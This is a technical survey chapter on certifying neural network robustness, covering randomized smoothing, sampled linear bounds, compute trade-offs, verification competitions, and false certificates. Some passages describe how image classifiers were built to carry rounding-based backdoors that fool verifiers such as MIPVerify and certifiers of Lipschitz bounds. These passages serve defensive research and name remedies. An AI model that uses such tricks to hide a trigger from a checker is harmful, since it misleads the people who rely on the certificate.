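How well smoothing handles $\ell_\infty$ perturbations depends on their size. The transformer's $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 covers an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 2.3/255, so its 57% is comparable to the 47.5% to 59% that GCP-CROWN verified on six smaller networks at 2/255. At 0.3 on MNIST, where GCP-CROWN verified 72%, smoothing would need an $\ell_2$ radius of 8.4. With 100,000 samples, that requires $\sigma$ to be at least 2.2, which is more than twice the distance from black to white. Few digits would remain recognisable under that much noise. On ImageNet, 2/255 corresponds to an $\ell_2$ radius of 3.04, and Cohen and colleagues verified 12% of images at 3.0.

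A smoothed classifier also needs perhaps 100 passes through the network for each prediction, while a network with a deterministic certificate still needs only one, because the certificate doesn't change the network. Someone who has to certify an existing network without changing its answers can't use smoothing.

### Putting sampled intervals into linear bounds

Other methods use samples to tighten linear bounds on the original network. PROVEN, from 2019, combines linear bounds with concentration inequalities, which limit how far a sum of random quantities is likely to stray from its average. The resulting probability is over randomly drawn perturbations. PT-LiRPA, by Marzari and colleagues, estimates the hidden intervals themselves. It draws points uniformly from the ball, runs them through the network, and records the smallest and largest input to each neuron. These values, with or without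 a correction, replace the proved limits in an ordinary backward pass.

In their two-input example, the true minimum is $-33$ and the backward pass gave a bound of $-42$. Intervals from 10,000 samples raise the bound to $-34.4$, or to $-34.9$ with the correction.

They then compared average certified $\ell_\infty$ radii on ten images per network, using 350,000 samples and a nominal confidence of 99%. The figures for PROVEN come from the PROVEN paper.

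| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Smoothing | CROWN with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST 2×1024, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST 3×1024, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST 2×1024, tanh | 0.0183 | 0.0292 | 0.0230 | 0.0295 |
| MNIST 3×1024, tanh | 0.0124 | 0.0136 | 0.0129 | 0.0257 |
| MNIST 4×1024, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR-10 5×2048, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
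| CIFAR-10 7×1024, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

PT-LiRPA has the largest radius on six of the seven networks, between 1.6 and 3.6 times CROWN's, and smoothing has the largest on the seventh. PT-LiRPA's total certification time was 1.3 to 3.5 times CROWN's, which Marzari and colleagues attribute to searching over larger radii. The four columns mix different kinds of radius. CROWN's guarantees the network's prediction for every perturbation within the radius. Smoothing's does the same for a different classifier, apart from a small chance of error from the random votes. PT-LiRPA's depends on whether random points reveal a neuron's extreme inputs. An attack could show that a radius is too large, but the comparison includes no attack radii.

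### What uniform samples miss

Sampling works well with two inputs because some points land near every corner of the ball. With many inputs, it doesn't. Take a neuron whose input is

$$z=\delta_1+\delta_2+\dots+\delta_{784},$$

with each $\delta_i$ between $-1$ and 1. Its true minimum is $-784$. For uniform random points, $z$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{784/3}$, or about 16, so the smallest of 10,000 samples is typically near $-62$. That is only 8% of the worst-case deviation, and 350,000 samples still reach only about 10%. An attacker who follows the gradient reaches $-784$ in one step.

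Such a gap can produce a false certificate. Let the margin be $1-\max(0,-200-z)$. In 10,000 samples, the ReLU's input typically stays between about $-262$ and $-138$, so the neuron looks stably inactive and the program gives a margin of 1 everywhere. But the input can reach 584, where the margin is $-583$. CROWN would avoid this error because it computes the limits of the first hidden layer exactly.

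PT-LiRPA's basic guarantee is not violated here. It promises, with a chosen confidence, that the bounds hold for a chosen fraction of the ball, such as 99.9%. In the example, inputs with a negative margin fill less than $10^{-33}$ of the ball. (The paper's formula for the number of samples applies to one limit of an interval. For 99% confidence and 99.9% coverage it gives 4,603 samples, while covering both limits at once takes 6,636.)

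Marzari and colleagues offer a second guarantee, meant to hold for every input in the ball. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be the two smallest sampled values. PT-LiRPA lowers its estimate of the minimum by

$$\frac{Y_2-Y_1}{(1-p)^{-a}-1},$$

where $p$ is the permitted failure probability and $a$, estimated from the sample, describes how quickly values become rare near the minimum. The idea is sensible if the samples come close to the true minimum. In the sum of 784 inputs, the typical gap between the two smallest samples is about 4, so the correction would have to be 180 times the gap to reach $-784$, and nothing in the sample shows that the range extends so far.

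This guarantee as printed has two further problems. First, if the probability that a sampled value lies within $t$ of the minimum is proportional to $t^a$, the exponent in the formula should be $-1/a$. The printed and corrected versions agree only for $a=1$. For the sum, $a$ is 784, and with $p=0.01$ the corrected exponent gives a correction of about 78,000 gaps, while the printed one gives less than a thousandth of a gap. Second, the overall confidence for $m$ neurons is $1-2mp$, which is negative for networks with more than 50 neurons at $p=0.01$, the value the paper uses to measure the estimation error.

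Sampled intervals can still lead to correct output bounds, because the relaxation adds slack that may be enough to cover the values the samples miss. For one image and one MNIST network, Marzari and colleagues computed the exact range of each of the ten scores, and their sampled bounds contained all ten ranges. They report similar results for the other networks they tested, but give figures only for this one.

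The reliability of their competition results also depends on the number of inputs. On one set of CIFAR-10 problems with 16 adjustable parameters, adding PT-LiRPA to alpha-beta-CROWN settled the two problems that had timed out and cut the total time from 1,554 to 409 seconds. On TinyImageNet it settled six more problems, raising the number declared safe from 15 to 21. But those images have 9,408 inputs, and for a sum of that many, 350,000 samples reach less than 3% of the worst-case deviation, so the six extra answers deserve much less trust than the two on CIFAR-10.

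Marzari and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection. They say that probabilistic and provable methods differ in nature, and offer theirs as a complement for problems that exact verifiers can't finish. They also argue that a formal verifier is too strict for some purposes, since one altered pixel is enough to fail an entire region, however rare such inputs are. This defence is fair if the disturbance is random, as with sensor noise, but it doesn't help against an attacker, who will look for the inputs that random samples miss.

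## Deciding how much computation to spend

Computing a tighter certificate can take from a few milliseconds to several hours per image. The same extra computation can enlarge the certified radius by a third on one network and by almost nothing on another.

### The first measurements

In 2019, Lyu and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how much optimised bounding lines tighten certificates and how much computation they take. They compared CROWN with two methods that improve on it. FROWN searches for the best lines, while an LP keeps several fixed lines per neuron, two below each ReLU and up to three on each side of a sigmoid. Both ran on a single CPU. The table gives average certified radii on MNIST classifiers, with average seconds per image in brackets.

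| Network | Norm | CROWN | FROWN | LP |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 layers of 20, ReLU | $\ell_1$ | 3.80 | 4.08 (1.7) | 4.22 (195) |
| 5 layers of 20, ReLU | $\ell_2$ | 0.535 | 0.571 (1.1) | 0.559 (42) |
| 5 layers of 20, ReLU | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0261 | 0.0278 (1.3) | 0.0287 (12) |
| 20 layers of 20, ReLU | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0183 | 0.0240 (43) | 0.0245 (199) |
| 5 layers of 20, sigmoid | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0153 | 0.0174 (1.4) | 0.0170 (17) |
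| 20 layers of 20, sigmoid | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0131 | 0.0166 (45) | 0.0153 (1,860) |
| 5 layers of 100, sigmoid | $\ell_2$ | 0.323 | 0.377 (12) | 0.249 (9,369) |

In the first row, FROWN adds 0.28 to the radius in under two seconds. The LP adds another 0.14 but takes more than three minutes. On a network with five ReLU layers of 100 neurons each, the LP had not finished an $\ell_1$ problem after 6,000 seconds, while FROWN took 13 seconds.

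The choice of norm affects the LP's running time much more than FROWN's. On the smallest ReLU network, the LP took 16 times as long for an $\ell_1$ ball as for an $\ell_\infty$ ball. This is probably because an $\ell_\infty$ ball limits each pixel separately, while an $\ell_1$ ball constrains all 784 pixels jointly and needs an extra variable for the size of each pixel's change. FROWN only swaps one dual norm for another, so its running time hardly changes.

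The LP usually gives tighter bounds than FROWN on ReLU networks but looser ones on sigmoid networks. On a ReLU network, an LP that also computes the hidden intervals gives a bound at least as tight as any choice of single lines. On a sigmoid network, the LP's three fixed lines only roughly follow the curve, while FROWN can move its tangent to tighten the bound.

The second row contradicts this, because the LP's radius is smaller than FROWN's, which could not happen if both methods had solved the same problems correctly. In the last row, the LP also did worse than CROWN. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the solver may not have reached the optimum, or that the random choice of test images distorted the averages. Either way, the $\ell_2$ figures for the LP are unreliable.

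### Why the gains vary

The LP was too slow to use on CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer. The next table shows the percentage by which FROWN increased CROWN's average radius on those networks.

| Layers | ReLU, $\ell_1$ | ReLU, $\ell_2$ | ReLU, $\ell_\infty$ | Sigmoid, $\ell_1$ | Sigmoid, $\ell_2$ | Sigmoid, $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 | 18.3 |
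| 6 | 2.7 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 21.0 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 31.0 | 28.7 | 37.7 |

Sigmoid networks gain more from optimisation because every neuron has at least one line to optimise, often two, and because CROWN's fixed rule suits sigmoids poorly, as the one-neuron example showed.

The gain tends to grow with depth because a narrower interval in one layer narrows the intervals in the next. If each layer contributed 1.4%, the total gain would be about 7% after five layers and 32% after twenty. FROWN's gains on the 20-neuron ReLU networks were similar, at 6.5% to 7.4% with five layers and 30% to 35% with twenty, depending on the norm. The pattern is rough, since the six-layer ReLU network above gained less than the four-layer one in two of the three norms.

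That network also produced the one negative result, a fall in the average $\ell_2$ radius from 0.3745 to 0.3723. The fall has several possible causes. Without shared lines, a narrower hidden interval can loosen the output bound. On layers this wide, FROWN also optimises neurons in groups, which may tighten a group's bounds overall while loosening some of them. The search may stop short of the best lines, and a difference in the test images could also explain a change this small. A program can rule out such losses by running CROWN first and reporting the larger of the two radii, since both are valid.

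A large percentage increase can also be tiny in absolute terms. The best result in the table, 37.7%, is an increase from 0.0024 to 0.0033. If pixels run from 0 to 1, 0.0033 is still less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

### Time and memory on current hardware

LeCates and Wu (2026) timed 20 rounds of slope optimisation in their program, Luna, and in the Python library auto_LiRPA. The table gives the average seconds per problem. The CPU runs used 40 cores and the GPU runs used one Nvidia A100. The times are for computing one set of bounds for a fixed input region, so a search for the largest radius would take several times as long.

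| Networks | Parameters | Luna, CPU | Luna, GPU | auto_LiRPA, GPU |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 13.1 |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 8.4 | 5.3 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 44.9 | 13.3 | 25.4 |

For the two smallest types of network, the GPU made Luna slower. Startup also takes a large share of the time on small problems. Luna takes about 0.5 seconds to start and auto_LiRPA 4.8, so someone with thousands of small problems would save time by loading the program once and keeping it running.

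The GPU matters most for the largest networks. On the CPU, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem, Luna finished 170 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, while auto_LiRPA timed out on every problem with the larger of the two networks. On the GPU, both programs finished all 200. The CPU average for CIFAR-100 therefore covers only the 100 problems that both programs finished.

Memory can run out before time does. Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that CROWN needed more than 12 GB for a single CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. To bound every neuron in a layer, CROWN stores a matrix of coefficients between that layer and each earlier one. For two layers of 32,768 neurons each, one such matrix takes 4.3 GB in 32-bit numbers. Optimisation uses more memory still, because automatic differentiation keeps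 intermediate results until it has computed the gradient.

Linear bound propagation (LBP), a faster variant of CROWN, works forwards. It expresses each layer's bounds directly as linear functions of the input, so it only stores matrices between the input and a layer. With 3,072 inputs, the 4.3 GB matrix shrinks to 0.4 GB. LBP's bounds are looser than CROWN's, but it takes less time. On a normally trained MNIST classifier, interval arithmetic took 6 milliseconds per image, LBP 27 and CROWN 250. A system that has to certify 30 camera images per second has 33 milliseconds for each, so on that network it could use LBP but not CROWN.

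Newer hardware has relaxed the memory limit, since the A100 used in the 2026 tests has 80 GB. A program can also bound a wide layer in batches. Bounding 1,000 neurons at a time reduces the matrix in the example to 0.13 GB but requires 33 separate passes.

### What the verification competitions show

Alpha-beta-CROWN came first among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues ranked in the 2026 VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also came first the year before. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer within the time limit, however quickly it answers, and loses 150 for a wrong one. In 2026 the time limits averaged about two and a half minutes per problem and ranged from 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers to an hour for an aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million inputs. The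 ranking therefore reflects how many problems a tool can solve in a few minutes.

One entry, SuperSimple, shows how far the basic methods go. It runs an attack, then CROWN, then optimised slopes, without branching. It came ninth on a machine without a GPU, but the four tools below it had entered only 11 to 17 of the 30 benchmarks, so beating them is not much evidence. A more informative comparison is with Bright, which adds branch and bound on a GPU and came seventh despite entering only 11 benchmarks to SuperSimple's 30. Each benchmark counts equally, so branching appears to help a lot once a few minutes are available.

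The eight highest-ranked tools all chose the GPU machine, whereas in 2025 PyRAT had still come third on a CPU. The algorithms are also still improving. In 2025, the alpha-beta-CROWN team reported that a new way of discarding parts of the search more than halved the time needed to prove that neural controllers are stable.

Verifiers have also become easier to write. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, combines slope optimisation with branch and bound on a GPU. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

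### Setting the controls

A program should stop as soon as the margin's lower bound is positive, as Li and colleagues describe for alpha-beta-CROWN. However, this saves nothing on images that are never certified, which can take most of the computation. Suppose CROWN certifies 60 of 100 images, five rounds of optimisation certify another 15, and the last 25 remain uncertified after 100 rounds. If the initial CROWN bound and each round of optimisation take one full pass per image, the 75 certified images use 150 passes and the other 25 use 2,525. Lowering the limit to 20 rounds saves 2,000 passes without losing any certificates in this example, though on other networks some images are certified only after many rounds. Running an attack first also helps, because an image with a known adversarial example needs no bounds.

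Measuring verified accuracy at a fixed perturbation size takes one test per image, but finding a certified radius requires a search. Narrowing a range of 0.4 to less than 0.001 by repeated halving takes nine tests. For ReLU networks, the program can start each test with the slopes from the previous one, since any slope from 0 to 1 is valid at every radius.

**Hidden intervals.** Most of the computation in each round goes into the hidden layers. With ten classes, the final pass carries nine rows of coefficients, one per rival class. A pass that bounds a layer of 2,048 neurons carries 2,048 rows for the lower limits and another 2,048 for the upper. It therefore makes sense to start by computing the hidden intervals once and optimising only the final pass, then optimise the hidden intervals too if that fails. A program can skip the stable neurons, but this saves little on normally trained networks.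 Lyu, Guo and colleagues found that more than 95% of the neurons in one such network were unstable.

**Groups of neurons.** FROWN can search for separate lines for each neuron's upper and lower limits, which takes 4,096 searches for a layer of 2,048 neurons. Sharing lines within groups of 64 neurons reduces this to 64 searches. Larger groups save time but give looser intervals. Small groups make most sense in narrow networks.

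### Training for certifiability instead

In 2023 Mangal and colleagues argued that certification is mainly useful for networks trained for it. Such training can let a fast, loose method certify a network well, perhaps fast enough to check each input as it arrives. For networks that are already trained, they cited tools that settled at most 80% of the problems on a small adversarially trained network, with up to five minutes needed per problem. They also noted that certified training had reached higher verified accuracy, and that for $\ell_2$ perturbations nobody had reported useful results on adversarially trained networks of the size used in the competition.

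The $\ell_2$ point is weaker now, because affine-image SDP-CROWN with branching verifies 42% to 96.5% of the images on three small adversarially trained networks. The other points still hold. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (*CTBENCH*, 2025) trained the same seven-layer convolutional network in several ways. On the adversarially trained versions, a branch-and-bound verifier given 1,000 seconds per image certified none of the first ten. Ten images is a small sample for any one network, but the result was the same in all five combinations of data set and perturbation size.

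*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports some of the best current results for this network. Its method, AD-CERT, trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher on attacked images while improving the network's interval bounds. The table compares the two networks for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. All figures are percentages of test images, and the column for normal training comes from Mao and colleagues.

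| Data, size | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, teacher | Teacher, attack failed | Accuracy, AD-CERT | Verified, AD-CERT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 93.8 | 98.9 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3 | 88.7 | 72.4 | 79.2 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3 | 73.6 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 40.1 | 28.2 |

If the goal is verified accuracy and retraining is possible, certified training works clearly better than tightening the certificates of a network that is already trained. At the same perturbation sizes, GCP-CROWN, applied to already trained networks, reached 72% verified accuracy on an adversarially trained MNIST network and at most 59% on six CIFAR-10 networks.

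The loss of ordinary accuracy is negligible on MNIST but severe on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation size of 8/255, AD-CERT's ordinary accuracy is 20 percentage points lower than its teacher's and nearly 38 points lower than the normally trained network's. A different architecture may help more than a better training method. SortNet, which doesn't use ReLUs, is verified as robust on 40.4% of images at that size and has an ordinary accuracy of 54.8%.

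It is also unclear whether the certified CIFAR-10 networks are more robust than their teachers. At 2/255, the best attack failed on 72.4% of images for the teacher and 68.4% for AD-CERT, so the teacher may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it. On MNIST, AD-CERT is more robust, because its verified share of images exceeds the highest share the teacher could achieve.

Mangal and colleagues dispute that accuracy has to suffer. They cite a proof that if different classes lie far enough apart, some function classifies every input correctly and a simple Lipschitz bound exactly certifies its robustness on all of them. The proof doesn't show that training can find this function, and they acknowledge that a ReLU network would need extra capacity to approximate it. The 2026 figures suggest that current training on CIFAR-10 still falls far short of this ideal.

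Retraining isn't always an option. The owner of a network may lack the training data or need new approval for any change to the weights. An auditor has to assess the network in use, which a certificate for a retrained replacement doesn't cover. In these cases, tightening the certificate is the only way to prove more about the original network.

The two approaches also work together. Melis and colleagues verified their networks with alpha-beta-CROWN, and Mao and colleagues used another branch-and-bound tool. On TinyImageNet, giving less weight to the interval bounds in training increased ordinary accuracy. It also increased verified accuracy until the weight became too small, at which point verified accuracy collapsed. A stronger verifier may therefore allow lighter regularisation and a more accurate network.

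Tightening barely helps networks trained purely on interval bounds. On one such CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, intervals verified 29.9% of images, CROWN-IBP with the usual area rule for the slopes verified only 14.3%, and LBP with the same rule verified none. Setting every lower slope to zero guarantees a bound at least as tight as the interval bound, but the best result was only 30.0%. Most of the neurons were stably inactive, so almost none needed relaxing.

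### A decision table

The table assumes a trained network, a GPU, and one image at a fixed perturbation size. The time limits are approximate, and a method in a later column is worth running only if the earlier ones return "unknown". For networks of any size trained on interval bounds, interval arithmetic is the method to try first.

| Norm | Activation | Hidden neurons | About a second | Up to a minute | Several minutes or more |
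|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | ReLU | Up to a few hundred | CROWN | Optimised slopes, including those for hidden intervals | Branch and bound, or an exact solver |
| $\ell_\infty$ | ReLU | Thousands or more | LBP or CROWN-IBP | Optimised slopes, then branch and bound | Branch and bound with cuts |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Sigmoid, tanh | Any that fit in memory | CROWN | Optimised tangents, with neurons in groups | Separate tangents for each neuron |
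| $\ell_\infty$ | GELU, Swish, Mish | Any that fit in memory | Interval arithmetic | SLiR's initial lines | SLiR with optimised slopes |
| $\ell_1$ | ReLU | Up to a few hundred | CROWN | Optimised slopes | LP |
| $\ell_1$ | ReLU | Thousands or more | LBP | Optimised slopes, with neurons in groups | More rounds and smaller groups |
| $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ | Sigmoid, tanh | Any that fit in memory | CROWN | Optimised tangents, with neurons in groups | Separate tangents for each neuron |
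| $\ell_2$ | ReLU | Up to about 65,000 | Product of norms | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | The same with branching |
| $\ell_2$ | Any | Too many for linear bounds | None | Randomized smoothing, if a majority vote may replace the network | Smoothing with more samples |

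## Checking that the enlarged region is valid

All these methods use numerical optimisation, which the user may stop early and the computer carries out with rounded arithmetic. Stopping early is often harmless, but rounding and programming errors have produced false certificates in several leading verifiers.

### Which unfinished optimisations are safe

Stopping slope optimisation early can only make the certified radius smaller, because any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, as Xu and colleagues note. Consider the margin

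$$m(x) = \max(0,x) - 0.5x - 0.1, \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

It is negative at $x=0$, so no sound method can certify this interval. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line $\alpha x$ gives

$$m(x) \ge (\alpha-0.5)\,x - 0.1 \ge -|\alpha-0.5| - 0.1.$$

The bound is $-0.6$ at $\alpha=1$, rises to $-0.4$ at $\alpha=0.8$ and reaches the true minimum, $-0.1$, at $\alpha=0.5$. It is never positive at any $\alpha$ where the search might stop.

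A primal LP solver searches over the input $x$ and the neuron's output $h$ instead. The point $x=h=0.6$ satisfies all three triangle constraints, and the margin there is $0.6-0.3-0.1=0.2$. If the solver stops there and the program treats 0.2 as the minimum, the program certifies an unsafe interval, because a certificate needs a lower bound on the LP's minimum and the value at a feasible point is an upper bound.

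LP solvers usually also return multipliers, and the program can turn these into a valid bound even if they are inexact, as long as they are non-negative. Suppose the solver gives weight 0.52 to $h \ge x$ and 0.47 to $h \ge 0$, although the weights should sum to 1. Subtracting the weighted constraints from the margin leaves $0.01h + 0.02x - 0.1$. With $h$ in $[0,1]$ and $x$ in $[-1,1]$, this is at least $-0.12$, a valid bound slightly below the LP's minimum. Lyu and colleagues report that Wong and Kolter avoided LP solvers by using a feasible dual solution.

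An exact solver that runs out of time also gives two numbers, the lowest margin it has found and the lower bound it has proved, and only the lower bound can support a certificate.

Lipschitz certificates have a similar problem. Power iteration, a common way to estimate a matrix's spectral norm, approaches the norm from below, so stopping early overstates the radius. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, the norm is 2, but the first estimate from a starting vector with equal entries is 1.58, which makes the radius 26% too large. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose and approaches the norm from above. For the same matrix, its first three estimates are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001, so none of them overstates the radius.

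### How rounding produces false certificates

Computers store real numbers with a limited number of digits, about seven in the 32-bit format and sixteen in the 64-bit one. In the 64-bit format, $10^{17}+1$ rounds to $10^{17}$. The sum $10^{17}+1-10^{17}$ therefore gives 0 if the computer adds from left to right, but 1 if it adds the 1 last.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built this sum into a network. They attacked MIPVerify, the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which uses a mixed-integer solver. The solver adds the terms in a different order from the network, so it calculates that a neuron always outputs 0 when it can output 1. They used this neuron to trigger a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its prediction to the next digit. Every test image therefore has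 an adversarial example within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1, but MIPVerify reported them for only 4.38% of images, the same share as for the original classifier.

Weights of $10^{17}$ are easy to spot, but Zombori and colleagues could spread them over 20 layers, with a typical weight of about 6.5 in each. They also found a defence that changes every weight at random by up to a billionth of its value, so that the huge weights no longer cancel. This disables the backdoor about half the time, and in a test where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of images. The defence works against this attack, but the researchers expect that other attacks are possible.

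False certificates can also occur on ordinary networks. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images and dimmed each one until MIPVerify only just certified it. They then looked for a perturbed image whose margin was smaller than the rounding error, using five ways of computing convolutions in the machine-learning library PyTorch. They found an adversarial example inside the certified region in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and convolution method. Of these 82, 32 were found with Winograd, a fast but less accurate algorithm.

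CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so its looser bounds protected it from rounding errors there. Jia and Rinard could still make it produce a false certificate with a network built for the purpose. Tightening a certificate removes some of the slack that protects against rounding errors, and a search for the largest radius ends where the proved bound is barely above zero. Rounding therefore needs more attention in tightened certificates than in plain linear bounds.

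Even when a verifier calculates exactly, its certificates can be false because the deployed network still rounds. Murray tested a formally verified Lipschitz certifier that computes in exact fractions. On three normally built networks, he found false certificates only at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. At the usual radii, an attack restricted to 8-bit images found none. He then added a million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the attack now refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.3. On a CIFAR-10 network modified in the same way, it refuted 370, or 7.9%.

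Rounding is thus a small practical risk at ordinary radii for a network from a trusted source, but a serious one if the supplier benefits from passing the check. Murray also describes backdoors that make a network misbehave only in certain environments, depending on the order of additions or the precision of the computer.

### False certificates from randomized smoothing

Floating-point rounding can invalidate certificates from randomized smoothing, even though smoothing treats the network as a black box. Voráček and Hein (2022) show this with a one-line classifier in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. Let $a = 210/255$, and let the classifier return 1 if the computer finds that $(x-a)+a$ equals $x$, and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the two are always equal. In floating-point arithmetic, they are equal for practically all noisy copies of $a$ but for only 46% of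 noisy copies of 0. With $\sigma=0.5$ and 100,000 samples, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around $a$, but the vote changes at 0, which is only 0.82 away.

The classifier can detect which input the noise was added to because rounding leaves a trace in the last digits. Voráček and Hein extended the idea to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They certified all of them at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3, although each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

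Their remedy is to round every noisy image to whole brightness steps. The program draws the rounded noise directly, using random integers, so the last digits no longer carry information about the original image. In the one-line example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which is valid. On ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, verified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when the program used the same noise for all images, and to 31.7 seconds when it drew fresh noise for each. Reusing noise doesn't weaken any single certificate, but it means that errors on different images are no longer independent.

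### Programming errors and hidden counterexamples

Ordinary bugs can be harder to notice than rounding errors. If one verifier certifies a difficult problem and no attack succeeds, there is usually no known answer to compare with. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points and to resist attacks elsewhere. An attack with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps per start found none of the 206 planted counterexamples they kept. Any verifier that certifies a region around one of these counterexamples must contain an error.

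Alpha-beta-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, each wrongly certified all ten planted cases on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small blocks of values with their means. Both tools compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which returned wrong bounds without warning when the blocks overlapped. The library's developers have fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou, a third verifier, wrongly certified 29 cases on one tanh network and two vision transformers. Marabou's developers suspected its connection to an external solver, but nobody has established the cause. The 2024 version made no such error on the tanh network and doesn't support the transformers.

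The two tools that used the same library were both affected by its error, so agreement between verifiers is weak evidence unless they compute their bounds independently. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition included a version of this benchmark in which every problem has a counterexample.

### Allowing for rounding and what it costs

Jia and Rinard warn that certifying a radius of 0.1 and reporting 0.09999, a common precaution against rounding errors, guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify those errors by any amount. A safe allowance for them needs a proved limit on their size. If every score of the deployed network is within $D$ of its exact value throughout the ball, the margin between any two scores is within $2D$ of its exact value. A lower bound above $2D$ on the exact margin then certifies the deployed network.

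Outward rounding protects the verifier's own calculations from rounding errors. Whenever a result falls between two representable numbers, the program rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. With three decimal places, for example, $1/3$ becomes the interval $[0.333,\,0.334]$. The intervals always contain the exact value but widen with every operation.

Murray measured how much verified accuracy drops when the certificate also covers the network's rounding. He compared his own Lipschitz certifier with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, on networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. The table gives verified accuracy in per cent. The results in the third column use measurements from a 64-bit run of the network in place of some worst-case estimates. DeepPoly used a smaller $\ell_\infty$ region inside the $\ell_2$ ball, so the drop in accuracy within each tool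 matters more than the difference between the two.

| Data | Lipschitz, exact arithmetic | Lipschitz, 32-bit | Lipschitz, 32-bit, measured | DeepPoly, exact arithmetic | DeepPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
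| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

DeepPoly loses so much because it adds an allowance for every product in the calculation, and these allowances build up over wide, deep networks. Neither tool loses any certificates if the network runs in 64-bit arithmetic, but with 16-bit numbers neither certifies anything. Murray says that alpha-beta-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and several other leading verifiers assume exact arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

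Modelling every bit of the computation is more faithful but much slower. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the program verifier ESBMC, in its basic configuration, correctly settled 162 of 912 problems and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another verifier, PeSCo, wrongly declared at least ten unsafe programs safe.

Jia and Rinard also suggest restricting the network to coarse steps, so that rounding can remove any small differences between implementations. A verifier can then model the computation exactly, but the restricted network is different from the original and needs its own certificate.

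### Checking the proof separately

A verifier can save its proof for a much simpler program to check. For an LP bound, the proof is the list of multipliers. The checker confirms that they are non-negative and recomputes the bound in exact fractions, so the bound's validity does not depend on the solver's tolerances. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that this check takes time proportional to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

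The same idea works for optimised slopes. The search can run in fast, imprecise arithmetic, because only the final slopes matter. A second program then uses those slopes to repeat the backward passes once with outward rounding, for both the hidden limits and the margin. This adds about one round of passes to a search that may have used 20 or 100 rounds, although each added pass is slower.

Branch and bound produces a proof tree. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how Marabou saves this tree and how a checker traverses it, recomputing linear combinations at the leaves. If rounding has produced a wrong answer, the check fails at a leaf and the user gets a warning. The tree can be very large. Short proofs for every safe network would imply NP = coNP, which would settle an open problem.

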